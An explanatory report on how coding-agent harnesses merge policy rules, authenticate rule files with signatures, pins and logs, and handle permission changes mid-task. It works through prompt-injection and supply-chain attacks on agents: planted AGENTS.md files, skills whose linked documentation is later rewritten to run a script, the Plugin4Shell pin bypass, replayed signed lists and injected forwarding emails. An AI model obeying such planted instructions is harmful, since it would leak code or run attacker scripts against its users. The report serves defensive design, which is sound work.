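Anthropic's *Deploy managed settings* describes one such switch, for companies that deliver organisation settings to the same machine in several ways. The switch determines whether Claude Code uses only the highest-ranked source or merges them all. Claude Code reads it only from the highest-ranked source that contains either the switch or a policy, so nobody can use a lower source to add that source's rules to the merge. This applies Rissanen's principle, since the party with the most authority decides how to combine its rules with everyone else's.

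### What a fixed set of algorithms leaves out

A company might want an upload to require permission from both the security team and the maintainer. Li, Wang and colleagues point out that XACML's standard algorithms could not express this rule, or voting rules such as permitting a request if more policies permit it than deny it. XACML allowed new algorithms but had no language for describing them, so programmers had to add each one by hand to every decision point that used it.

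Li, Wang and colleagues designed such a language, called PCL, with two ways to define an algorithm. In the first, the author fills in a table that combines two verdicts. This is their table for a version of deny-overrides:

| | Permit | Deny | NotApplicable | Indeterminate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Permit** | Permit | Deny | Permit | Indeterminate |
| **Deny** | Deny | Deny | Deny | Deny |
| **NotApplicable** | Permit | Deny | NotApplicable | Indeterminate |
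| **Indeterminate** | Indeterminate | Deny | Indeterminate | Indeterminate |

The decision point combines the first two verdicts, then combines the result with the third, and so on. If *g* is the table and *x*<sub>1</sub> to *x*<sub>*n*</sub> are the verdicts, then for more than two verdicts

*f*(*x*<sub>1</sub>, …, *x*<sub>*n*</sub>) = *g*(*f*(*x*<sub>1</sub>, …, *x*<sub>*n*−1</sub>), *x*<sub>*n*</sub>)

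For the upload to drop.example, O's Deny and M's NotApplicable give Deny, and that Deny with the planted rule's Permit gives Deny again.

This method remembers only one of four values at each step, so it cannot count. It cannot even require two separate permissions, because after the first Permit it has no way to record that it has seen one and needs another. PCL's second method therefore uses the numbers of policies that returned each verdict. For example, an author can permit a request when more than half of all the policies permit it:

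#Permit > #Deny + #NotApplicable + #Indeterminate

Counting ignores order, so this method cannot express the first-applicable algorithm. Together, the two methods cover all the algorithms that Li, Wang and colleagues considered natural. The researchers also added PCL to an existing XACML implementation from Sun Microsystems.

Voting would make the company more dependent on authentication. If the side with more votes wins, an outsider can plant two copies of the same permission and outvote O. To prevent this, the decision point would have to count authors instead of rules and verify that they are different people. Under the strictest version of a rule requiring all policies to agree, a policy that does not apply counts as disagreement. Because O doesn't mention ci.example, it would block the maintainer's upload even if no outsider interfered.

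### When a rule fails with an error

PCL treats an error as uncertainty about what the rule would have returned. If O fails because the approved list is unavailable, its verdict could have been Deny or NotApplicable. The decision point combines each possibility with M's Permit:

*g*({Deny, NotApplicable}, {Permit}) = {Deny, Permit}

The result stays uncertain because it depends on the missing information. If the error had been in a second permission instead, the result would be Permit either way.

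XACML 2.0's version of deny-overrides could refuse a request that no rule had denied. Li, Wang and colleagues give an example with two policies. One contains a prohibition that does not apply and a permission that fails with an error. The other permits the request. XACML 2.0 counted any failed policy as a Deny, so it refused the request, although no rule could have denied it. The current OASIS definition tracks whether a failed rule could have returned Permit, Deny or either, and would permit this request.

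The same problem arises in harnesses when a settings file contains a typing error. If an entry in an organisation's settings is invalid, Claude Code drops it, records a warning and enforces the rest. For some security settings, it assumes the strictest value. For example, if the list of permitted MCP servers as a whole is invalid, it permits none. It ignores a malformed minimum version so that an administrator's mistake cannot stop everyone's agents from starting. Claude Code treats users' and repositories' settings files more harshly, rejecting the whole file if any entry is invalid. One mistake by a repository's maintainer could therefore disable every prohibition in its settings file until somebody acted on the error report.

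### Why Cedar lets every prohibition win

Amazon Web Services (AWS) took a different approach with Cedar, its open-source policy language, and built in a single algorithm. Cutler, Disselkoen and colleagues (2024), in *Cedar*, define it as follows. Let *S* be the set of policies whose conditions the request meets. Then

Allow, if forbids(*S*) = ∅ and permits(*S*) ≠ ∅; otherwise Deny

Cedar allows a request only if at least one rule permits it and no rule forbids it. In the company example, Cedar would refuse drop.example because O forbids it, allow ci.example because M permits it, and refuse docs.example because nobody permits it.

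AWS's *How we designed Cedar to be intuitive to use, fast, and safe* explains the reasons with an imaginary photo-sharing application. A user named Jane lets friends see an album, and the application stores this choice as a permission. The album includes a photo of a receipt, which Jane has tagged as private. The application's operator has written a prohibition that stops anyone else from viewing private photos, so Jane's friends can't see the receipt despite her mistake. The operator can let users write permissions without reviewing them all, because no permission can weaken the prohibition. The company could let its maintainers write permissions without reviewing them all for the same reason.

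The order of policies makes no difference in Cedar. A reader can work out what a set of policies allows without knowing the order in which they were loaded, and an author gains nothing by getting a policy loaded first. Order independence also helps with speed, because the software can evaluate policies in parallel and skip those that cannot apply. Skipping a relevant prohibition would be dangerous, but Cutler and colleagues used the proof assistant Lean to prove that their method of selecting policies never does this. They also proved that prohibitions always override permissions and that nothing is allowed without a permission.

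Cedar has the weakness of deny-overrides, so a planted prohibition would still block uploads to ci.example. The company would need to restrict who can write prohibitions more tightly than who can write permissions. Even a very specific permission cannot make an exception to a prohibition. The exception has to be written into the prohibition itself, after the word "unless", so whoever writes O controls its exceptions.

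*How We Built Cedar* (2024) reports that Cedar ignores a policy that produces an error, which is riskier when the policy is a prohibition. If O referred to information missing from the request, Cedar would decide without O, and any permission for that host would take effect. AWS provides a validator that catches most such errors by checking policies against a description of the application's data before anyone uses them. The company would have to run it on every change to O.

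AWS already uses Cedar policies to decide whether an agent may make a tool call in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore, its service for running agents. According to AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies*, a policy's conditions can refer to the call's parameters, so O could check the destination of an upload made through a tool.

### How harnesses merge their layers

Coding agents use several methods at once, one for each kind of rule. The table draws on documentation from Anthropic and OpenAI, on *The Codex CLI Instruction Stack* (2026), and on Docker's *Permissions*, which covers Docker's agent software.

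| Kind of rule | How the harness resolves a conflict | Closest standard algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| AGENTS.md files from several directories (Codex) | Gives all of them to the model, the nearest one last | None: the model decides |
| AGENTS.override.md beside AGENTS.md (Codex) | Loads only the override file | First-applicable |
| Organisation's requirement against a user's setting (Codex) | Replaces the user's value with one that complies | First-applicable, organisation first |
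| Settings with a single value (Claude Code) | Takes the value from the highest level that has one: organisation, command line, personal settings for the project, repository, user | First-applicable |
| Permission rules (Claude Code) | Merges the lists from all levels, then checks deny, ask and allow in that order | Deny-overrides |
| Permission rules (Docker) | Checks deny, allow and ask in that order | Deny-overrides, but allow beats ask |

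OpenAI expects the nearest AGENTS.md file to override earlier guidance because it comes later in the prompt. However, the models that Laddha and colleagues tested tended to favour the first of two conflicting lines in a message.

Many developers expect the AGENTS.md nearest to the edited file to win. That makes sense for coding conventions, because the people who maintain one part of a project know it best, but for security rules it favours whoever can add a file deepest in the directory tree. The planted AGENTS.md is the nearest to every file in the outsider's package, so it would take precedence there over the maintainer's file at the top of the repository.

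Permission rules in Claude Code behave more predictably because the harness enforces them. Anthropic notes that a more specific rule doesn't override a broader one, so if a company denies all commands that start with "aws", a rule allowing one harmless aws command has no effect. Other mechanisms can't get around a prohibition either. For example, Anthropic explains that a hook, which is a program the harness runs at a set point such as just before a tool call, can deny a call, but if it approves one, Claude Code still checks the deny and ask rules.

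When the model combines several commands in one line, Claude Code runs the line without asking only if every part is allowed, and a deny rule that matches any part blocks the whole line. Li, Wang and colleagues could not express this kind of unanimous consent in XACML, though Claude Code applies it to the parts of one request instead of to several authors.

The order in which an agent checks "ask" and "allow" rules affects what a careless or malicious permission can do. Suppose a developer wants the agent to ask before every git push, and another rule allows all git commands. Claude Code still asks, but Docker's agent finds the matching allow rule first, so the ask rule never takes effect. Docker's documentation warns about this and advises narrowing the allow rule. With Docker's order, anyone who can add one broad allow rule can therefore override the developer's ask rules.

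Claude Code merges permission lists from all levels, and a prohibition in the repository's settings overrides a permission in the organisation's. A contributor who gets such a prohibition accepted could block everyone's work on the project. An administrator can prevent this with a setting that makes Claude Code ignore all permission rules except the organisation's, but this also discards useful rules from users and maintainers.

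Administrators in the same organisation can also override each other's rules by accident. Suppose the security team installs O's list of approved hosts as a file on each laptop, and another administrator then sets a default model for everyone in Anthropic's online console. Online settings rank above files, and by default Claude Code uses the highest-ranked source and ignores most of what the others contain. The list in the file therefore no longer applies, unless an administrator has also locked the list to hosts from the organisation's own sources. Claude Code shows no warning, although its status command lists the sources it skipped.

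Merging the sources would keep O's list, but it would also add any permissions and hooks from lower-ranked sources. Anthropic therefore advises merging only if administrators control every source below the highest. Several teams can each have their own file in the organisation's settings directory. Claude Code combines the lists in these files, but if two files give different values for the same setting, it uses the value from the file whose name comes later alphabetically, so a team could override another team's value by choosing a later filename.

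For some settings, the stricter value wins regardless of who wrote it. Claude Code, for example, can publish a session's output as a private web page. An administrator, a developer or a repository can each turn this off, and nobody else can then turn it back on. Letting any of them object is reasonable here because a false objection only removes a convenience, whereas a false objection to uploading builds could stop a release.

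### Rules that no program can match to a request

All these algorithms need a result from each rule. A program can work out whether a host is on a list, and Cedar's designers left loops out of the language so that evaluation always finishes. But most rules in an AGENTS.md file are natural-language sentences. Suppose the maintainer writes "Don't share internal code with outside services", and the agent is about to include four lines of an error message in a public bug report. Two employees could reasonably disagree about whether those lines are internal code, and no procedure can compute an answer that the maintainer never decided on.

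A language model can still judge, but its mistakes then affect the algorithm's result. Suppose a model recognises 95% of the uploads that the text version of O forbids. For the other 5%, it returns NotApplicable, so a planted permission decides the result even under deny-overrides. An outsider can also choose wording that makes such mistakes more likely.

A harness could handle doubtful cases the way PCL handles errors. If the model can't determine whether a prohibition applies, the verdict could be either Deny or NotApplicable, and combining it with a Permit leaves the outcome undecided, so the harness could ask the user. This would work only if the model could identify such cases and the harness did not ask so often that users approved everything.

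Claude Code's auto mode, in which a classifier, rather than the user, reviews the agent's actions, already combines prose with fixed categories. Users and administrators write rules in plain language and put them in lists such as "allow", "soft_deny" and "hard_deny". The classifier has to interpret each rule, but the rule's author has stated which category it belongs to. Claude Code does not read these lists from the settings file that a repository shares with everyone who downloads it, so a contributor cannot use that file to add rules.

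People also infer exceptions when they read written rules, but permission systems do not. If one file prohibits all uploads and another allows uploads to ci.example, most readers would treat the second rule as an exception to the first. A harness that checks prohibitions first would block those uploads. Neither reading is wrong, but a company that moves its rules from text into settings may find that their meaning has changed.

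Even specialists have trouble defining rules in ordinary language. Ramli, Nielson and Nielson wrote a formal definition of XACML 3.0 because its official English description led to ambiguity and misinterpretation. In the ACAL draft, OASIS made the pseudocode for each algorithm binding and the English descriptions only explanatory. With a formal language, a program can also check the effect of an edit. Cedar's analysis tools can establish whether two sets of policies allow exactly the same requests and, if not, produce a request on which they differ, but nobody can run an equivalent check on two versions of an AGENTS.md file.

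### Rules that order an action

Many of the rules that agents load require an action, such as running the tests before each commit, rather than permit or forbid one. For example, the malicious AGENTS.md that Forever Security found in a Downloads folder told the agent to install a package before starting the user's task. The standard verdicts don't include "must", so a combining algorithm has no verdict to return for such a rule.

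If the agent tries to install the package, the harness can still check that action against the rules that apply, as it would any other request. But a developer who has allowed the agent to install packages without asking has, in effect, also allowed a stranger to order an installation. Permission rules limit what the agent may do, and orders determine what it does within those limits.

The closest counterpart in XACML is the obligation, an operation that a policy attaches to its decision and that the enforcement point should carry out when enforcing that decision. M could permit uploads to ci.example on condition that the enforcement point logs each one. When the decision point combines several policies, it passes on only the obligations of those that agree with the final decision, so if another policy overrules M, the enforcement point doesn't receive M's obligation.

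This gives an outsider another opening if nobody has authenticated the rules. The outsider could plant a policy that permits uploads to ci.example, as M does, but adds an obligation to send a copy to drop.example. Under deny-overrides, M and the planted policy both return Permit, so the company gets the decision it wants, and the enforcement point receives both obligations. If the enforcement point makes the copy without submitting a new request, nothing checks the copy against O. Under permit-overrides, the decision point can stop at the first Permit it finds, and the policies may come in any order, so the planted obligation might arrive only some of the time.

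An enforcement point can carry out only the operations its programmers provided, which limits the damage, whereas a model will attempt almost anything that someone can describe. An obligation also takes effect only after a request, but an AGENTS.md file can require an action that nobody requested. The company could reduce both differences by moving some instructions from prose into hooks. A hook that runs the tests before each commit will run them even if the model ignores its instructions. Because a hook runs code on the developer's machine, the right to add one deserves closer control than the right to add a sentence. Anthropic lets administrators block the hooks in user and repository settings.

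Orders can also conflict with each other, and the standard algorithms don't resolve these conflicts. One file may tell the agent to combine all its changes into a single commit, and another to commit each change separately. Two files may each tell the agent to follow their instructions first. PCL selects which policies' obligations to pass on without checking their content, so it would return two contradictory orders if their policies agreed on the verdict. In a harness that delivers orders as text, the model has to choose between them.

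## What does a signature on a rule prove?

Reduction and the combining algorithms work only if the software knows who issued each rule. A digital signature can partly show this, because a program can check which key someone used to sign a file. But a valid signature doesn't show that the signer had authority over uploads, or that the rule is still current. In 2026, researchers got altered plugins and instructions past related checks in widely used agents.

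### Hashes, signatures, pins and logs

A hash function turns a file of any length into a short fingerprint, called a hash. The same bytes always give the same hash, and changing a single letter gives a different one. Nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same hash under a modern function such as SHA-256, so matching hashes are very strong evidence that two files are identical. They don't show who wrote the files, since anyone can compute a hash.

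For a digital signature, the signer has a private key *sk*, which they keep secret, and a matching public key *pk*, which they give to everyone. To sign a file *F*, a program computes the file's hash *H*(*F*) and applies the private key:

*σ* = Sign(*sk*, *H*(*F*))

Anyone with the public key can then run Verify(*pk*, *H*(*F*), *σ*). The check succeeds only if the file is unchanged and the signature was made with the matching private key.

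Pinning means accepting only one exact version of something, usually identified by its hash. Git, which most code repositories use to track changes, identifies each commit (a saved state of the project) by a hash. If a company reviews a plugin at one commit and pins it, the publisher should be unable to substitute other code later. Requiring only a signature is more permissive, because the publisher can sign a new version that nobody else has reviewed.

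A transparency log is a record that its operator can add to but cannot secretly rewrite. Many logs use a Merkle tree, in which the operator hashes every entry, then repeatedly hashes the results in pairs until a single hash, the root, remains. Changing any entry changes the root. To prove that a log of a million entries contains a particular rule, the operator needs to supply only about 20 hashes, one for each level of the tree. A log cannot stop a thief from signing a rule with a stolen key, but if the harness accepts only logged rules, the thief has to put the forged rule in the log, where the key's owner can find it. This protection depends on the owner checking the log and the operator showing everyone the same one.

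### Signing a rule file and checking it in the harness

Suppose the company wants its agents to load AGENTS.md files only from its maintainers. A harness could do this in six steps:

1. The security team lists the public keys it trusts, the owner of each, and the subjects on which that owner may write rules. It puts the list in the administrators' directory, where the agent cannot change it.
2. The maintainer edits AGENTS.md and reads the final text. A signing program creates a short record with the file's hash, its repository and path, a version number and an expiry date. The maintainer signs the record with a key on a hardware device that requires a touch, so an agent running under the maintainer's account cannot sign alone.
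3. When the harness finds an AGENTS.md file, it reads the bytes into memory once. If it checked the file and then opened it again, another program could replace the file in between.
4. The harness looks up the key in the security team's list, verifies the signature on the record, and compares the hash in the record with the hash of the bytes in memory.
5. It checks the repository, path, version number and expiry date, and whether the key's owner may write rules on this subject.
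6. If every check succeeds, it adds those same bytes to the context and records the issuer. Otherwise it leaves the file out and tells the developer.

The planted AGENTS.md fails at step 4 because the outsider can sign it only with a key that isn't on the list. The repository and path prevent a subtler attack, in which someone copies a properly signed file from a test project with looser rules into the main repository.

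The signature check determines only which files the harness loads as rules. The agent may still open a planted file with a tool and follow the instructions in it.

Leaving out a file that fails the check is safe if the file only grants permissions. But if it contains a prohibition, an outsider could remove the prohibition by changing one byte. The security team's list should therefore also name the files that must be present, and the harness should not start without them.

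The harness also has to deliver the whole file it verified, or truncation could remove a signed prohibition. Imported files need their own signatures, or the signed record has to include their hashes.

### Why the model should not do the checking

Putting the signature in the context and asking the model to verify it would be simpler but unreliable. Verification requires exact arithmetic on very large numbers, and a model may get it wrong or report success without doing it. Even if the model ran a verification program instead, the unverified text would already be in its context and could influence how it ran the program or read the result. An outsider could also include a forged tool result reporting that the signature is valid, or a line telling the model how to answer, as in the tests by Edelman and colleagues.

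A company might instead tell the model to follow only rules that contain a secret phrase. Anyone who can read a rule file can see the phrase, and an injected instruction may get the model to repeat it. An outsider who learns the phrase can add it to any rule, because it isn't tied to the rule's text. A signature doesn't need to be secret, because it fails verification on any text other than the one it was made for. The model may also follow a rule that lacks the phrase, since the requirement to check for it is only another instruction in the context.

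### What a valid signature leaves open

The table applies this to the maintainer's rule M, which permits uploads to ci.example.

| Question | Does a valid signature answer it? | What else the company needs |
|---|---|---|
| Which key signed these exact bytes? | Yes | Nothing |
| Whose key is it? | No | A trusted list of keys and owners |
| May that person write rules about uploads? | No | An administrative policy such as W |
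| Is the rule still current? | No | Version numbers and expiry dates |
| Did the key's owner intend to sign it? | No | Protected keys, a way to revoke them, and a log |
| Is the content harmless? | No | Review of the text, and limits on what the agent can do |

A valid signature would not authorise the version of M that permits every host, just as it does not authorise a malicious step in an authenticated prompt.

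If someone steals the maintainer's key, the company can revoke it by telling every harness to stop accepting it. But the thief can write any date in a signed record, so the dates don't show which rules the maintainer signed before the theft. A log of when each rule arrived can help identify them. The company could also require two people to sign the most important rules, so that one stolen key is not enough.

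Signatures help when a repository changes hands. AIR, a security company, reports that 925 skills were hijacked through their repositories, affecting 134,000 agents. Someone who takes over a repository controls its address and contents, but doesn't automatically get the former maintainer's private key. A harness that required a signature from that key would reject the new owner's version.

A signature on harmful content is as valid as one on harmless content. A maintainer who copies a rule file containing invisible characters, as in Pillar Security's attack, would sign the hidden instructions along with the visible ones. Automated scanning doesn't solve this problem. Trail of Bits' *The sorry state of skill distribution* (2026) describes getting malicious skills past the detector at the skill marketplace ClawHub, Cisco's scanner and all three scanners on the marketplace skills.sh. The researchers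 wrote three of their four test skills in less than an hour. If a marketplace signed every skill that passed such a scan, its signature would be no better evidence of safety than the scan.

### An old rule with a valid signature

Signatures let the company store rules in places it doesn't fully protect, because the harness will detect any alteration. Suppose the security team distributes the approved list for O as a signed file in the shared repository. Version 7 includes builds.example, a server the company rents. When the company gives up the server, the team removes it from the list and signs version 8. The outsider then registers the lapsed domain name.

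The outsider's package runs code during builds. That code copies version 7 and its signature from the repository's history over version 8. Nobody has altered version 7, so its signature is still valid. A harness that checks only the signature will again let the agent upload source code to builds.example. This is a replay attack, the reuse of an old but genuine message. A replay that restores an earlier version is also called a rollback.

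The Update Framework, an open design for distributing software updates securely, uses version numbers and expiry dates against such attacks. A harness that followed it would record the highest version it had accepted and reject anything lower, so a developer's laptop that had already accepted version 8 would reject version 7.

A new laptop has no earlier version to compare against, so it would accept version 7 until that version expires. Expiry also limits an attacker who blocks updates so that the harness keeps using an old list. If each version is valid for seven days, the attacker can keep a laptop on an old version for at most seven days after the team signed it.

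A company with many rule files could use The Update Framework to avoid having people re-sign all of them every week. The framework uses a small timestamp file that expires quickly and that a server can re-sign automatically. The timestamp file points to a snapshot file, which lists the current version of the other signed files and so prevents an attacker from combining an old version of one with new versions of the others. The most powerful keys can stay offline, so an attacker who breaks into the server does not get them.

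The harness has to store the highest version number where the agent and build scripts cannot write. If the outsider can delete that number, the laptop has nothing to check a list's version against, just like a new laptop. The outsider can also make an expired list look current by setting back the computer's clock, if they have access to it. If the security team wants to return to the text of version 7, it can sign that text again as version 9.

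If Codex's signed organisation requirements expire and it cannot fetch new ones, it continues without them. Dropping an expired rule is the cautious choice when the rule grants a permission, but it is riskier than keeping the rule when it is a prohibition such as O, because an out-of-date list of approved hosts usually protects the company better than no list.

### The pin that four agents did not check

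A plugin is a package of additions to an agent, such as skills, commands and connections to MCP servers. A plugin marketplace publishes a catalogue that lists each plugin's address and can pin the plugin to a reviewed commit. On September 17, 2026, AIR's *Plugin4Shell* disclosed that Claude Code, Codex, GitHub Copilot and Gemini CLI requested the pinned commit but did not check that they had received it.

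Anyone who controlled a plugin's repository could use the pinned hash as the name of its default branch (the branch Git uses unless told otherwise), and Git would then deliver that branch instead of the pinned commit. For Gemini CLI, the branch had to be named FETCH_HEAD, the name Git uses for whatever it fetched last.

The attacker could be the plugin's author, someone who stole the maintainer's account, or a new owner of the repository. The marketplace and its reviewers could have done everything correctly. AIR calls the attack "zero-click" because an agent can install the substituted code without any action by the user.

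According to AIR, GitHub is effectively the only host that rejects branch names resembling a commit hash, so the first version of the attack works only on pinned plugins stored elsewhere. That restriction doesn't protect Gemini CLI, because FETCH_HEAD does not resemble a hash. AIR sells its own plugin marketplace, so it has an interest in making others look unsafe, but fixes from two vendors support its finding.

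The repair is small. As Constantin (2026), in *Plugin4Shell*, explains, the agent has to identify the commit that is actually on the disk and stop if it differs from the pin. Digital Matters' *Plugin4Shell* (2026) compared AIR's account with the vendors' own pages on September 27, 2026, and gives the latest status for each product:

| Product | Fixed version | Status on September 27, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
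| Claude Code | 2.1.179 | Fixed in June; Anthropic confirmed this to AIR, but the release notes do not mention it |
| Codex | 0.146.0 | Fixed; the list of changes includes the new check, and AIR verified it in August |
| GitHub Copilot | None reported | No sign of a fix in GitHub's published changes |
| Gemini CLI | None planned | Google is retiring the product for most users and will not repair it |

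Digital Matters also found no CVE identifier, the standard public number for a security flaw. A company that relies on those numbers to find out-of-date software could miss the problem, so it should check version numbers directly. GitHub's documentation describes a pinned plugin as unaffected by later branch changes, which shows that administrators need to test a documented guarantee before relying on it.

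### A skill that changed after review

Even a working pin covers only the files at the pinned commit. In June 2026, AIR demonstrated this with a skill called brand-landingpage, which offered to build a web page with Stitch, Google's design tool. *Anatomy of a Malicious AI Skill* (Hoppe, 2026) traces the skill through its public GitHub record and identifies the original report as *The Story of Skills*, which Niv Hoffman and Or Nevo of AIR published on June 22.

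AIR submitted the skill to a popular collection of 156 skills with about 36,000 GitHub stars, and the maintainers accepted it after a few days. The skill contained no malicious code. It told the agent to make sure the Stitch software was installed, to treat the linked documentation as "the ground truth", and to handle the installation without bothering the user. Hoppe points out that an honest author could have written the same instructions for a new product. But the documentation link led to stitch-design.ai, which was controlled by AIR, not Google.

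At first, the link led to Google's documentation. The Hacker News (2026) reports that scanners from Cisco and NVIDIA, and those on skills.sh, examined only the skill's files and found nothing wrong. After people installed the skill, AIR changed the linked page to tell agents to download and run a script. The script only sent the user's email address to AIR, but an attacker's script could have read files or reached internal systems.

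AIR says the skill reached about 26,000 agents. Nobody has confirmed this number, and AIR used the report to promote its marketplace. But the method doesn't depend on the number, and the skill's file was still public when Hoppe wrote in September.

If the maintainers had signed the skill, the signature would have stayed valid throughout, because a signature covers only the bytes signed, and those bytes did not change. The same would apply to the release skill in the example if it told the agent to follow instructions on a web page.

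A publisher could include the linked documentation in the signed package, or put its hash in the signed file and have the harness check the page against that hash before the model reads it. The skill would then stop working whenever the documentation changed, until somebody reviewed and signed the new version. That is inconvenient for fast-changing software, but without either measure, whoever controls the page can rewrite the agent's instructions at any time.

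The problem extends beyond web links. In Claude Code plugins, a skill may invoke a command that calls a script, which connects to an MCP server (Red Hat, 2026). The user agrees only to the installation. A signature on the plugin covers the script if the package includes it, but not what the server returns.

### Signing each tool call

Jamshidi, Nafi and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable Manifest Signing and Transparency Enforcement for Secure MCP-Based LLM Pipelines*, apply signatures to the requests that a model makes to MCP tools. In their design, software turns each request into a structured record called a manifest:

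*M* = (*M*<sub>u</sub>, *M*<sub>m</sub>, *τ*)

*M*<sub>u</sub> contains the parts that the user can see, such as the task. *M*<sub>m</sub> contains the tool, the requested access and other technical details, and *τ* is the time. (This *M* is unrelated to the maintainer's rule.)

The software first puts the manifest into a standard format, so differences in spacing or field order don't change its hash. It then checks that the required fields are present and consistent, that policy allows the tool and the access, and that the timestamp is recent enough. If any check fails, it rejects the request. Otherwise it signs the hash with a key kept in a hardware module that the model cannot read. A verifier checks the signature before the tool runs, and it also adds the manifest to a transparency log.

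Jamshidi and colleagues tested the design with three models and up to 50,000 manifests. The checks and logging added less than 5% to the running time. In simulated healthcare, finance, document-search and multi-agent tasks, verification took 3.8 to 4.8 milliseconds on average, and the system rejected 98.7% to 99.4% of the invalid requests. The researchers also switched off one component at a time:

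| Version | Invalid requests accepted | Replays detected |
|---|---|---|
| Complete system | 0.8% | 99.1% |
| Without signatures | 18.7% | 61.3% |
| Without the time check | 11.4% | 22.8% |
| Without the log | 1.9% | 98.5% |
| Without the standard format | 6.7% | 95.2% |

Replay detection fell without the time check, which fits the example of the old approved list, where a signature alone was not enough. But a time check still lets someone reuse a request for a short period, so the harness would also have to record which requests it has accepted.

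These measurements are weak evidence about real deployments. Most of the workload was synthetic, and the paper's table of settings still has placeholders for the hash function, signature scheme and number of runs. A correct program should reject every request with an expired date or an invalid signature, so the 0.8% of invalid requests that got through suggests a fault in the system or the test. Only about 80% of verifications succeeded, partly because news of revoked keys reached the verifier late. At the largest workload, more than 80% of the signatures came from one key, so anyone who stole it could have forged most kinds of request.

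The design signs the tool call but not the tool's description. If an MCP server changes a description to include an instruction to upload files to drop.example, the model reads that instruction before any manifest exists. The policy check may still block the resulting call, but if policy allows the call, the system will sign it.

### What vendors and marketplaces sign today

The usual safeguard for plugins is an optional pin. According to GitHub's release notes, version 1.0.70-0 of Copilot's command-line agent added a setting to pin a plugin to an exact commit. Red Hat warned in August 2026 that Claude Code plugin updates carry no version pin or content hash, so reinstalling a plugin fetches whatever is on the default branch at that moment. AIR's account shows that Claude Code supports pins in marketplace catalogues, so the warning probably concerns plugins whose catalogue entries lack one.

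A pin in a catalogue also depends on who controls the catalogue. According to GitHub's documentation, when marketplaces share a name, Copilot's command-line agent gives priority to GitHub's built-in one, then one the organisation has configured, then one the user has added. A user therefore cannot accidentally replace the company's marketplace with a stranger's of the same name. The ranking depends on where the marketplace was configured, not on a signature from the plugin's publisher.

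Signatures are more common on commits. GitHub's *Copilot cloud agent signs its commits* (April 2026) announced that the agent signs every commit it makes, which lets it work in repositories that require signed commits. GitHub marks these commits as "Verified", which shows that the agent made the commit and that nobody has altered it since. GitHub would apply the same mark if the agent added a line to AGENTS.md because of a stranger's bug report.

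The signature still distinguishes the agent from the maintainer, so if W doesn't cover the agent's key, the harness can reject the line until a maintainer signs it. A repository setting that only requires signed commits would accept the line, because the agent's own signature meets that requirement.

Tool descriptions have less protection. Jamshidi and colleagues note that the basic MCP specification does not require signatures on tool-use manifests, and their own design leaves descriptions unsigned. A harness could store a hash of each description when the company approves the tool, and ask for approval again if the server later sends a different description. This would detect changed instructions, but it would also interrupt developers whenever a vendor corrected a spelling mistake.

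Some marketplaces may also verify publishers' signatures, but a company doesn't have to depend on that. It can copy a reviewed skill and any documentation the skill needs into a repository it controls, then sign the copy with its own key. The harness then needs to trust only the company's key, and a later change by the publisher has no effect until someone at the company signs it.

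## Who may change the rules in the middle of a task?

A signed rule from an authorised author can still be the wrong rule for a task, because people usually write rules before they know what the task will require. Suppose a developer asks the company's agent to publish a release by following the release ticket. The maintainer wrote in the ticket that the documentation should go to docs.example. That host is on the approved list, but no rule permits uploads to it yet, and the agent doesn't know it needs this permission until it reads the ticket. If the harness grants permissions based on a ticket's contents, anyone who can comment on the ticket can ask for permissions too.

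In *Architecting Secure AI Agents*, Xiang, Zagieboylo and colleagues (2026) argue that agents often cannot avoid rule changes in the middle of a task. An agent debugging a program cannot know in advance which logs it will have to read or which files it will have to run. Even a missing software package can force it to change its plan, and a new plan often needs new permissions. They consider telling harmless updates from malicious ones the central research problem.

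Existing systems fix the rules in advance, generate them from the user's request, update them from tool results, or ask the user about each action.

### Rules fixed before the agent reads anything

In CaMeL, which Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues proposed in 2025, one model turns the user's request into a program before seeing any outside data. As the program runs, a second model extracts values from emails and files, and policies written in code determine which tool calls may use those values. In a simplified example from Xiang and colleagues, the agent may create a calendar event only if all attendees are trusted. Outside text cannot add steps to the program or permissions to the policies.

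However, CaMeL cannot plan a task when the steps are in the data, as with the release ticket. *Trident* (2026), which proposes a rival design, tested CaMeL with GPT-4.1, mostly on tasks of this kind. No attack succeeded, but CaMeL completed only 116 of 1,215 runs. In 574 runs, it denied a call because the call depended on untrusted data, even though the call contained nothing from the attacker. In another 377, the second model failed to extract what the program needed.

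### Rules written from the user's request

*Contextual Agent Security* (Tsai and Bagdasarian, 2025) describes Conseca, a Google design in which a model writes a new policy for each request. The model receives the request, the tools' documentation and any context the developer has marked as trusted, but not the contents of emails or other tool results. Ordinary code then enforces the policy. If the user, Alice, asks the agent to answer urgent work emails, the policy might allow it to send mail only from Alice, only to work addresses and only with "urgent" in the subject line. The policy would also forbid deleting emails.

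In a small trial of 20 tasks, the agent completed 12 on average with Conseca, 14 with no policy and none with a policy that forbade all changes. The researchers also planted an email asking for messages about security vulnerabilities to be forwarded. Without a policy, the agent forwarded them even when the user had only asked it to sort emails. Conseca blocked the forwarding in every task except "perform the tasks in urgent emails".

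In that task, the user had let the content of the emails determine the actions, so the request did not contain enough information for a precise policy. Tsai and Bagdasarian call this a fundamental limitation. Their prototype also trusts the names of files and folders. The outsider in the company example chooses the file names in the package, and could use one to pass an instruction to the model that writes the policy.

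*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) raises the further objection that the model planning the actions still reads untrusted text, so an attacker may get it to combine permitted actions in a harmful way. Gemini CLI offers Conseca as a setting that is off by default.

### Rules updated from tool results

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) lets the policy change as the agent learns more. In its example, a user asks the agent to carry out a to-do list that Alice has emailed. The first policy permits only a search for that email. One task on the list is to post a summary of recent emails to Slack, so a model proposes adding permission to read emails, look up the user's Slack name and post a message. One of the recent emails contains an injected instruction to forward the whole inbox to eve@evil.com, and the model may propose permitting that too.

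Progent therefore checks each proposal with an SMT solver, a program that determines whether a set of logical conditions can all hold at once. If *A*(*P*) is the set of tool calls that policy *P* allows, a new policy *P*′ narrows the old one when

*A*(*P*′) ⊆ *A*(*P*)

Progent applies such changes automatically. Any other change needs a person's approval, unless a setting accepts or rejects all expansions. *When Answering Is Administering* (Fei, Fei and colleagues, 2026) proves that a system that doesn't record who wrote each rule can safely accept only changes that keep every forbidden call forbidden. It also proves that a system with this record can safely let each party lift its own restrictions.

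The solver cannot determine whether an expansion serves the user. Requests to allow docs.example and drop.example are both expansions, and both arrive in tool results. A narrowing can also help an attacker. If the policy allows Slack messages to anyone, an injected update that limits them to the attacker's account passes the test because it grants no new permission, but it blocks the message the user wanted to send.

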